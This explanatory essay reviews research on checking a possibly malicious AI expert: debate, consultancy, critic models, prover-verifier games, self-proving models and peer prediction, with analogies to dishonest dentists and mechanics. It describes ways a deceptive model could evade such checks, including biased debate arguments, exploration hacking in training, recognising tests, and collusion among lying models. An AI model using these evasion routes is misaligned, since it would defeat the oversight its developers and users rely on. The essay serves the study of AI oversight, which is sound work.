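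They then ran their own experiments, in which people knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people could talk freely with a model before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but the people it was helping were right only 69% of the time. Another group first read arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The longer 2025 version also reports that these arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

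The main experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and then had about 20 minutes to check it online, or around 16 hours per person in total. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

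The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right about 75% of the time, so both groups could have done as well by accepting every answer without research. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as a sign that it was right.

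Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right, but the freelancers should still have become less confident in the wrong answers on average. Suppose someone is 75% sure of each answer, and her research would expose one wrong answer in five. Her confidence should rise to about 79% when she finds no error and fall to zero when she finds one, so across all the wrong answers it should average about 63%. The freelancers' confidence in wrong answers rose, so they either missed the evidence against those answers or gave too much weight to whatever seemed to support them.

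GPT-4 wasn't trying to deceive anyone in this experiment. A malicious model could have written a list that sent people only to the true parts of its answer.

### Should the expert choose which side to defend?

In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, the model gave its own answer instead of one that the researchers had assigned. This is a form of open consultancy, a term introduced by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*. He argued that researchers should compare debate with this procedure instead of ordinary consultancy. His version also includes training:

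1. The expert picks an answer and argues for it.
2. The judge says how likely she thinks it is to be right.
3. The developers reward the expert according to her estimate.
4. After training, they accept whichever answer the expert picks.

Letting a possible liar choose which side to argue can be safer than assigning him one. Suppose the best argument for the truth would make the judge 70% confident in it, while the best argument for the falsehood would make her 60% confident. An expert who has learned to maximise his reward will choose to argue for the truth, even if he would rather deceive her. In ordinary consultancy, he would have to argue for the falsehood half the time.

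Roger argues that open consultancy can even work better than debate when judges are erratic. Suppose judges rate arguments for the truth at 52 out of 100 on average and arguments for the falsehood at 50, but individual ratings typically vary by 20 points either way. In a debate, the truth would get the higher rating only about 53% of the time. In open consultancy, an expert who knows the averages but can't predict individual ratings would always do better to argue for the truth. The expert can also work through a long calculation before choosing an answer, while a debater has to defend a fixed answer whatever the calculation shows.

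The COVID-19 study gives some support to Roger's main assumption, because judges accepted 84% of right claims and only 63% of wrong ones. A consultant who cared only about acceptance would usually have done best by telling the truth. But an adviser on commission also cares which claim the consumer accepts, and at those acceptance rates he would do better by lying if a false claim paid him at least 1.34 times as much as a true one.

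A researcher who had run consultancy and debate experiments replied that he and his colleagues made the expert wrong half the time because, if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it, without supervising it. When the expert is right only half the time, any score above 50% must come from the judge's own knowledge or from something she learned in the session. He thought open consultancy should be compared with "open" debate, in which the model also chooses its answer and then defends it against the next most convincing one.

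Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study with hidden texts, questioned whether truth has any advantage in consultancy. He said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept whichever one she heard alone. In a debate she would have to compare them. If the false argument is more convincing, an expert who can choose his side will lie every time, while one assigned a side at random will tell the truth half the time.

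Roger accepted that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AI systems, but said only experiments could show when this begins to matter. He also listed cases where open consultancy would fail, such as when the expert can argue equally well for either side, or can cause a catastrophe with a few bad answers before training corrects it. As of 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the expert.

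Ordinary consultancy is more useful for someone who has to audit an adviser, because it measures how well the judge can tell true claims from false ones. A high score in open consultancy may mean only that the adviser is usually right. But open consultancy has a more realistic rate of lying, and that rate strongly affects how often the judge's suspicions are correct.

### When lies are rare

Suppose a judge catches 80% of false arguments and wrongly flags 20% of true ones, which is better than the judges in the COVID-19 study did. In an experiment where half the arguments are false, she is right 80% of the time, and 80% of the arguments she flags are false.

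Now suppose that only 1% of arguments are false. Out of 10,000, she would flag:

| Arguments | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 true | 1,980 | 7,920 |

Of her 2,060 alarms, only 80 are correct:

80 / (80 + 1,980) ≈ 3.9%.

Her ability hasn't changed, but so many of the arguments are now true that she wrongly rejects far more true ones than she catches false ones. If she had trusted the expert every time, she would have been right 99% of the time instead of 80%.

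But always trusting the expert would catch none of the 100 lies, and a malicious expert may save his lies for the decisions that matter most. Her checking also reduces the share of accepted arguments that are false from 1% to 0.25%. Whether this is worth rejecting a fifth of all sound work depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly refusing an operation, for example, may do more harm than wrongly turning down a good fund, because the consumer can buy another fund but the patient may not get a second chance.

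The judge could raise fewer false alarms by requiring stronger grounds for suspicion. This example assumes that her suspicion follows a bell curve for true arguments and another for false ones. If she raises her threshold until she flags only 1% of the true arguments, about 21% of her alarms will be correct, but she will catch only about 26 of the 100 false arguments.

She could also ask two similar judges and act only if all three were suspicious. If their mistakes were independent, all three would flag about 51 of the false arguments and 79 of the true ones, so 39% of the arguments they all flagged would be false. But an argument that an expert designed to fool laypeople is likely to fool all three in the same way.

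The judge's flags are most useful if someone more reliable can follow them up. A trusted specialist who examined all 2,060 flagged arguments, about a fifth of the total, would find 80 of the 100 lies. Picking arguments at random, he would have to examine about 8,000 to find as many. In the hardest cases, though, the judge is relying on a suspect expert because she has no trusted specialist.

### A second adviser doesn't solve the problem

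Debate improved people's accuracy in every study above that compared it with consultancy, but it doesn't remove the problem of false alarms. Suppose a second expert argues against each of the 10,000 arguments, and the judge is right 70% of the time, as people were after the COVID-19 debates. If she is equally accurate about true and false arguments, she will reject 70 of the false ones and 2,970 of the true ones, so only 2.3% of her rejections will be correct.

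With the error rates from the COVID-19 consultancy sessions, 2.3% of rejections would also be correct. The judge would catch 70 lies with debate instead of 37 with consultancy, but would reject nearly twice as many sound arguments.

The way experts present their arguments can also sway judges who hear both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories they hadn't read. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, both using facts from the same story. In most of the debates, the researchers altered one side's arguments to exploit weaknesses in human judgement.

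On average, the alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only alterations that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. An arbitrary attempt at manipulation might therefore have less effect, but a malicious expert could select his arguments in the same way.

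Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when he spoke second. Because the researchers planned for about equal numbers in each group, overall accuracy must have been close to 52%, hardly better than chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the gap may be partly because the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first were easier.

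Only 30% of the participants could identify which side the researchers had altered. Of these, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of everyone else. But participants were asked which side had been altered after they gave their verdicts, so some may have decided that the side they had rejected must be the biased one.

Confidence is somewhat more informative after a debate than after consultancy. Across all participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61% of answers were right. Answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A judge who acted only on answers this confident would therefore leave most questions undecided and still be wrong on about a quarter of those she decided.

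Liu and colleagues found a larger difference in accuracy when they compared people by how they explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive. The researchers suggest telling judges to focus on physical evidence, but they haven't tested whether this would help. It might not, because people who do so unprompted may already be better at solving mysteries, and a malicious expert who knew the instructions would choose physical evidence that would mislead the judges.

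## Experiments in which a weaker model checks a stronger one

Experiments with human judges tend to be small, because people are slow and expensive. Researchers can run much larger ones by using a weak AI model as the non-expert and a stronger model as the expert. A weak model can judge thousands of arguments, and researchers can have it judge the same arguments again with one thing changed. They can also measure how much less capable the judge is than the expert. In one pair of models used by Elasky and colleagues, the judge could solve only a fifth as many puzzles as the expert.

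In other ways a weak model is a poor substitute for a person. In the October 2026 comparison of human and model judges, debate helped people but not weaker models. A model judge may also know more than a layperson. Many of the judges described below can read computer programs, which the financial adviser's client probably can't. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, the judge came from the same developer as the expert, so the two may share blind spots.

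The experimenters also need a reliable answer key. Elasky and colleagues ran automated checks on a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, which flagged problems in 57% of them, such as ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. They blame the answer key for the results of their earlier experiments with these tasks, in which debate seemed to raise the judge's false acceptances from 30% to 90%.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues published a broad early study with model judges, covering mathematics, coding, logic, questions about images, and texts hidden from the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report in *FindTheFlaws* (2025) that debate generally did better than consultancy in that study, especially when the experts could choose which answer to defend. But the gains were small or absent when the judge could see everything the experts saw, as an auditor often can, including the consumer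 with all forty pages in front of her.

### Adding a critic to five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with their proposer-critic debates. The critic was a second copy of the model that wrote the solution, and the two copies argued for two rounds before the weaker model gave its verdict. The researchers compared these debates with open consultancy, which has no critic.

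The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set. A correct program had to pass hidden tests. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could have had high accuracy by accepting everything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

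The table shows how much macro-F1 rose when a critic took part. The last two columns give the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted, calculated from the study's error rates.

| Expert / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Wrong solutions accepted without critic | Wrong solutions accepted with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points | 49% | 22% |
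| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 38% | 43% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions even with a helpful critic, and the experts in this study weren't trying to deceive anyone.

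On the puzzles, the judges also became more likely to accept a solution, right or wrong, after hearing the expert defend it. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 36% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solution, and 49% after the defence. For Opus 4.5, the figure rose from 40% to 70%. A judge worried about a malicious expert would therefore have been safer without the defence, although it did help the judges recognise correct solutions. False rejections fell from 17% to 1% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 35% to 4% for Opus 4.5.

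Adding a second advocate didn't solve this problem. In two of the coding pairs, the researchers had two copies of the expert each write and defend a solution, without seeing the other's work. The judge's score didn't change significantly in one pair and fell by 5.6 points in the other.

### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the three successful pairs from the other two. The critic had to be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The judge also had to check what the critic said instead of trusting and summarising it.

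One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram of connected points. Each point's branch is that point plus everything below it, and the sizes of all the branches had to add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest total is 5, from one point with two others directly below it (3 + 1 + 1). The expert's program rejected only totals below 3, so it wrongly treated 3 and 4 as possible.

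Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases from the problem and one other easy case, and approved the program. After the critic pointed out that the lower limit was wrong, the judge worked out the smallest total itself, tried three points with a total of 3, and found that the program failed.

In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was just as specific. It wrote that the program printed 4 when the input was 0, and that the right answer was 1. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

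The researchers measured how common such behaviour was by having another AI model review the judges' reasoning. In the successful pairs, the judges did checks of their own in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they gave after hearing a critic. In the gpt-oss pair, the rate was 67–82% without a critic and only 16–31% with one. The presence of a critic seems to have given this judge a reason to stop checking. (No person confirmed the reviewing model's labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact rates.)

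A simpler explanation for the results would be that models are better at checking solutions than at writing them. This was true of the stronger model in all five pairs, including the two where the critic didn't help. A critic that is good at checking adds little if the judge is equally good.

### Was it the argument or the evidence?

In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message did as well as judges who saw the whole debate, and gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For the Opus pair, this shorter procedure cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for the full debate.

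This suggests that the judges benefited from learning where to look rather than from watching two experts compete. In the tree problem, the judge had done badly at deciding whether the program was right. The critic gave it a question it could answer well, which was what the program does with three points and a total of 3. This is encouraging for auditing, because a critic can point to such a case without defending a rival solution.

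But in the successful pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within about 3 points of the critic's own score, which could also happen if they simply copied a better critic. A judge who copied would not resist a critic who lied. The reviewing model's labels suggest that these judges were checking, in which case they might resist such a critic. Elasky and colleagues didn't test this, because they never told a critic to deceive.

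Five pairs are also too few to show which condition matters. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the results don't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check. The pairs also differed in general ability and kind of task. The researchers describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits these five pairs.

Further tests on the first pair do support the condition that the critic must be better than the judge. When the researchers replaced the judge with a model as large as the expert, the critic's benefit fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The new judge did much better than the old one without a critic, but about the same with one.

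The benefit also depended on the judge's instructions, which originally told it to distrust the expert's defence and look for a failing case. Without these and two related instructions, the smaller judge did better on its own, and the critic's benefit halved to 7.3 points. In one debate under the original instructions, both copies of the expert rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it because of a supposed bug that the previous line of code made impossible. However, simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, so no single level of suspicion was best for every judge.

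All of these tasks have answers that a computer can verify. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also help with work such as experimental design, but they haven't tested this. A critic could tell the consumer that the fund's growth assumption is too high, but she couldn't check that criticism by testing the assumption on a small example.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in a summary when they also read critiques written by a model, according to Recchia and colleagues. Larger models wrote better critiques in that study, but their own work was also harder to criticise. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues found that model-written critiques also helped people spot flaws in computer code, although the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

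Elasky and colleagues found that, across the five pairs, critics approved between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions and objected to between 1% and 16% of the correct ones. In one puzzle, a critic worked out the right rule and answer, then misread a 6 in the expert's identical answer as a 7 and declared it wrong. When the expert quoted the row again, the critic repeated the objection.

The critic in the first pair caught 73% of wrong solutions and objected to about 5% of correct ones. About a quarter of the solutions were wrong, so 85% of its objections were justified. If only 1% of solutions had been wrong, about 13% of its objections would have been justified. The consumer would then need to check each objection before acting on it, and she may be no better at that than at checking the original advice.

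These studies assume that the critic reports what it finds. If the critic is a copy of a malicious expert, it may approve the expert's false claims, and a judge who trusts it will be more confident in them. Developers can test a critic on problems with known answers before relying on it, but good results are weak evidence if it can recognise a test.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and knowing why

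A judge may reject a flawed argument without finding the flaw. The rejection may be based on the argument's style, or on something harmless that looked like a mistake. Most experiments count this as a success because the verdict was right. But a malicious expert who learns what leads the judge to reject an argument can change the style and keep the flaw.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts marked or described the errors in most of the flawed solutions. A model first has to say whether a solution is flawed, and then what is wrong with it. Another model decides whether that explanation matches the experts'.

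Some models were much better at recognising that a solution was flawed than at identifying the error. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the error. The best model on that set identified the first error in 69% of flawed solutions. When the researchers also gave a model the correct solution, which an auditor doesn't have, it identified the error 79% of the time, so a model could find some of the missed errors with that help.

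Arguments that rightly called a program correct or incorrect, but for bad reasons, were harder still to check. The best model explained what was wrong with 40% of them and the human experts with only 26%, though the experts also disagreed about what the errors were. An adviser whose recommendation happens to be sensible could therefore give his client a lot of bad reasoning without being caught, and later use the same reasoning to support a bad recommendation.

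The best models often matched or beat the human experts. On the medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed answers, compared with 34% for a clinician working alone. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The flaws were mostly models' own mistakes or errors that people and models had inserted for the datasets, and Recchia and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might make different errors. A critic's score on these datasets also doesn't measure how well it would do against an expert who hides a flaw from that particular critic.

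### Training the expert to be checkable

The methods so far try to improve only the checking. Developers can also train the expert to write arguments that a weak checker can follow. In a prover-verifier game, they train a strong model (the prover) and a weak one (the verifier) against each other. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on school mathematics problems in 2024. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions, a "sneaky" prover to write convincing wrong ones, and a verifier to tell them apart.

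As Zhang and colleagues note, the training made solutions easier to check for people with limited time. It also made the prover worse at mathematics. The prover got 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the legibility tax. A prover that has to find an answer and explain it simply may give up answers it can't explain simply.

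Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss by giving the two jobs to different models:

1. The developers train a solver only to get the right answer, and then leave it unchanged.
2. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution to convince the verifier. It must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong.
3. The translator also plays a sneaky role, in which it sees the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one.
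4. The developers train the verifier on arguments from both roles, using an answer key to tell it which ones reach the correct answer.
5. They train the translator in both roles against the improved verifier, and repeat.

If this training worked perfectly, the verifier would accept every correct answer the translator presented and reject every argument for a wrong one. The second guarantee is a form of soundness. When the solver made a mistake, the translator would pass it on and the verifier would reject it.

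In the experiment, the solver got 57.0% of school mathematics problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation. A prover trained in the ordinary way scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee say the gap may be partly because the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. In the second round of training, the sneaky role took longer to find arguments that fooled the verifier, which suggests that the verifier had improved. The translations also became shorter and better organised, but the researchers didn't test whether people found them easier to check. Their models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024.

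Prover-verifier games account for malice, because half of the training consists of attempts to deceive the verifier. But the verifier learns to resist only the lies that the model in the sneaky role finds, and a more capable liar may find others. In Kim and Lee's version, the same model plays the honest and the sneaky roles. If it held back its best lies during training, the verifier would never learn to reject them. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to rule out this behavior, called exploration hacking, in debate. The developers also need problems with known answers, and can't be sure that what the verifier learns carries over to problems without them.

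Noga Amit and colleagues proposed self-proving models in 2024. Developers train these models to satisfy a verifier, which is a fixed procedure that people have designed and proved sound. Because the verifier is not trained, there is no risk that it has learned to check for the wrong thing. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the largest whole number that divides both 84 and 30. It can prove this by also outputting the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no number larger than 6 can divide them both.

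However it was trained, a malicious model can't get an answer that is too large or too small past this check. Zhang and colleagues explain that a self-proving model's verifier must be sound against every prover, while the model's success in convincing it is measured over a typical range of questions. Poor training therefore causes the verifier to reject more correct answers, but not to accept more wrong ones.

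*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models need someone to build the verifier by hand, and studies systems that learn the verifier instead. A learned verifier can handle tasks that have no known formal check, but its soundness depends on its training. Neither approach would help the consumer much, because nobody has a procedure for proving that a fund suits her, and she can't retrain her adviser.

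### Scoring answers against one another

Peer prediction needs neither an answer key nor a judge who understands the subject. Economists developed it to reward honest answers in surveys and online work that nobody could check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a small scoring model estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after reading another's. The second model's answer earns

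log(probability after reading it) − log(probability before).

Suppose the scoring model gives Bob's answer a 10% probability. If the probability rises to 40% after the model reads Alice's answer, she earns log 4, or about 1.39 points. If her answer is misleading and the probability falls to 5%, she loses about 0.69 points. The idea is that someone who understands a question can help predict what others will say about it, including their mistakes.

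Under certain assumptions, no model can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. The simplest version of this theorem assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second version allows limited differences between their beliefs, provided that there are many models.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of its lost accuracy. The scoring model had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Asking that small model to judge the answers directly worked less well, as did asking a judge with 7 billion parameters.

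The method worked better when the scoring model was much weaker than the models it scored. The researchers suggest that a weak scoring model relies more on what it reads because it can't work out the answer itself, and that this widens the difference between how honest and deceptive answers affect its predictions. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

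The method is still unreliable on single questions. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the model. The scores also tracked accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. Across areas of mathematics, models with higher scores tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.80), but there was almost no relationship in the humanities (0.02) and a negative one in general knowledge (−0.56).

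Peer prediction also only ranks answers. The best-scoring answer may be wrong, and if all the models make the same mistake, each answer will help to predict the others, so the mistake will not show in the scores. The method is therefore closer to adjudication than to auditing, although the scoring model needs no expertise.

The method's guarantee covers only a model that lies alone. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models with one, two or three liars. With a scoring model of 7 billion parameters, a single liar scored worse than the honest models, but when two or three models lied, the liars scored better. A much smaller scoring model usually still gave the honest answers higher scores when there were two liars, but its results were mixed with three. The researchers call collusion an unsolved problem. The method would therefore be least reliable for the consumer if she asked four advisers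 and three of them earned commission on the same fund.

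## How laypeople fare with experts in markets and courts

People dealt with dishonest experts long before they had AI models to check. They buy repairs and medical treatment from people who earn more by recommending more, and as jurors they hear expert witnesses paid by one side. Philosophers have asked what evidence a layperson could use to judge an expert, and economists and psychologists have measured how well people do in practice.

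### Five sources of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five things a layperson can consider: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, appraisals by people able to assess their expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He was considering a layperson choosing between two rival experts. The financial adviser's client has only one adviser, who may be lying, so most of these sources are less useful to her.

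A layperson usually can't get what Goldman calls direct justification for believing an argument, which requires confirming its premises and seeing that they support its conclusion. Indirect justification comes from seeing how well an expert handles an opponent's objections, but her adviser has no opponent. An expert's confidence is also weak evidence. Guerrero points out in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that a good coach would train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even if he had no real answer. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) expects well-prepared debaters to seem more convincing than genuine experts who lack their debating skill.

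The agreement of other experts is stronger evidence, but only if they didn't simply copy one another. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If advisers A and B both recommend a fund, the consumer should multiply her odds that it is good by

[Pr(A recommends it if good) / Pr(A recommends it if bad)] × [Pr(B agrees with A if good) / Pr(B agrees with A if bad)].

Suppose advisers recommend 90% of good funds and 30% of bad ones, and an investor starts out thinking a fund is equally likely to be good or bad. One recommendation raises her confidence that the fund is good to 75%. A second, from an adviser who reached his view independently, raises it to 90%. But if the second adviser goes along with the first adviser 80% of the time, whether the fund is good or bad, his agreement is not evidence about the fund, and she should stay at 75% even if a hundred such followers agree.

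A malicious adviser can also choose whom his client hears from. If 20 independent advisers each have a 30% chance of endorsing a bad fund, about six will endorse it, and he can give her only their names. Even if he doesn't filter the opinions she hears, she would find it hard to tell whether experts' opinions are independent enough. Levy points out that scientists constantly and rightly rely on one another. A biologist, for instance, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. An outsider would need detailed knowledge of the field to distinguish reasonable reliance from groupthink.

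Credentials mostly show that someone is an expert, which isn't in doubt when the expert is malicious. Guerrero separates four questions: whether someone is an expert, whether he is more of an expert than someone else, whether he believes what he is saying, and whether this particular advice is likely to be right. Genuine credentials help answer the first two. A malicious expert may have excellent credentials, but they don't show that he is sincere. Guerrero adds that professional bodies punish only the most flagrant violations.

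An expert's interests are more informative. Goldman cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared studies of new cancer drugs by source of funding. Researchers reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies' researchers may have distorted their results, or the companies may have paid only for studies of drugs they expected to do well. A reader can't tell which from the funding alone. Similarly, the consumer has good reason to be careful if her adviser earns commission, but she can't tell from the commission whether the fund is good. And if every available adviser earns commission, as Guerrero says of many services, knowing this doesn't help her choose between them.

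Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can check track records because a statement that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people in 2000 could have said whether Santa Fe would see an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone outside there that day will know. Likewise, a car owner can see that a repair got her car going again. When many repairs are possible, a mechanic who keeps finding the right one is probably not just lucky.

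Levy finds a gap in this argument. If a mechanic replaces the brake pads and the brakes work well, the owner knows that he can replace brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. She could ask how often her friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but her friends may drive differently or on different roads. A working repair is therefore good evidence that the mechanic is skilled but poor evidence that he is honest, so it does little to rule out a malicious expert.

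### Giving up on the test

Guerrero calls a situation a "strategic expertise context" when both sides know which of them is the expert, and the expert's interests differ enough from the layperson's that she has some reason not to trust him completely. He thinks these situations are very common, and that a layperson who simply believes the expert in one of them doesn't gain knowledge, even if he happens to be telling the truth. On a common view in philosophy, people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. The layperson could easily have met a dishonest expert, and she would have believed him too.

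Levy goes further and says philosophers should stop looking for criteria that would let laypeople sort good experts from bad. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert settles a question in someone else's field, and they treat such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that a layperson who applies Goldman's criteria does much the same with even less knowledge. To use them properly, she would have to decide how far the scientists in a field should rely on each other, or whether a source of funding has distorted their work, and these are questions for experts.

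He accepts that people use the criteria, but thinks they do so to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts its graduates, and someone who trusts a news channel trusts the experts it invites. People who reject climate science do the same, but start from worse sources. Checking credentials more carefully wouldn't help them, because they would still rely on the wrong institutions to decide which credentials count.

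This argument is most convincing for the long-running public disputes from which Levy takes most of his examples. As he says, disputes tend not to last when the experts' records are easy to understand. Those that do last are therefore the ones in which simple checks have failed, and they may make such checks look less useful than they are. The consumer would learn a lot from a one-minute search if it showed that her adviser had lost his licence, but a careful fraudster would have no such record.

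Levy wants to change people's surroundings, rather than teach them better tests, so that the experts who look trustworthy are more often trustworthy. He compares this to what happened when people began to buy from strangers and could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation. Governments, trade associations and stock exchanges then developed other ways to protect buyers. Researchers have tested how well some of these protections work when buyers can't judge what they are buying.

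### When buyers can't judge what they bought

A patient with a new filling may never know whether she needed it. Economists call such a service a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. The buyer can't fully judge the service even afterwards, and the seller often decides what the buyer needs as well as supplying it. Sellers can cheat by doing too much (overtreatment), doing too little (undertreatment) or charging for work they didn't do. A buyer may notice undertreatment because the fault remains, but overtreatment is harder to notice because the tooth or car works as it should.

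Researchers measure cheating by sending out undercover customers whose needs they already know. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. In 28% of visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Some of these dentists may have sincerely thought the patient needed it, but dentists with gaps in their schedules recommended unnecessary treatment significantly more often, which suggests that money played a part. Appearing better informed did not significantly protect the patient.

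For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), Schneider took a car with known defects to 40 garages. Mechanics recommended unnecessary repairs in about a quarter of visits and often missed real defects. A garage customer may be unable to tell incompetence from dishonesty, and pays for the wrong repair either way.

For *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter disabled one memory module in each of several computers and took them to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70 when the customer didn't mention insurance, and more than 80% higher when the customer said an insurer would pay, mainly because shops supplied unnecessary parts and charged for more working time. The computers had the same fault in both cases, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

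These experiments work only because someone the researchers trust has established what the patient, car or computer needs. A licensing body could use the same method by sending undercover patients to dentists. The dentists would not know which patients were testers, so they would risk being caught whenever they overtreated anyone. A single consumer can't do this, since she would first need an honest expert to tell her what treatment or repair was needed.

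### Second opinions, liability and reputation

A consumer can arrange a second opinion herself. Suppose 30 out of 100 patients need a filling, each dentist notices 90% of the real problems, and dentists recommend an unnecessary filling to 28% of healthy patients, as they did in Zurich. The table compares patients who accept the first recommendation with patients who agree to treatment only if two dentists independently recommend it.

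| Rule | Needed fillings | Unnecessary fillings | Patients left with untreated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation is enough | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Two dentists must agree | 24 | 5 | 6 |

The second dentist prevents about 14 unnecessary fillings, but about three more patients with real problems go untreated. (The figures in the table are rounded.) In practice the benefit would probably be smaller, because the two dentists' mistakes may not be independent, and a second dentist who hears what the first recommended may just agree.

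The option of a second opinion can also change what the first expert says. *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which sellers overtreated buyers less often when the buyers could pay for another diagnosis. A seller who recommends unnecessary treatment then risks losing the sale to a rival who gives more honest advice. This protection depends on the rival wanting the work, and it disappears if the two sellers collude.

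Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) compared several other protections in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In their laboratory markets, 936 people played buyers with large or small problems and sellers who knew which problem each buyer had. Liability, which prevented sellers from supplying a treatment that failed to solve the buyer's problem, made a crucial difference. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received helped little at best, and giving sellers the chance to build a reputation also had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased sales, but it didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable.

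Evidence from real businesses fits these results. In Zurich, the number of dentists in an area had no significant effect on overtreatment. Schneider presented himself to some garages as a possible long-term customer and to others as someone about to move away, and the prospect of repeat business didn't significantly improve the repairs. A customer who doesn't know that she paid for an unnecessary repair has no reason to go elsewhere next time and may recommend the mechanic to friends.

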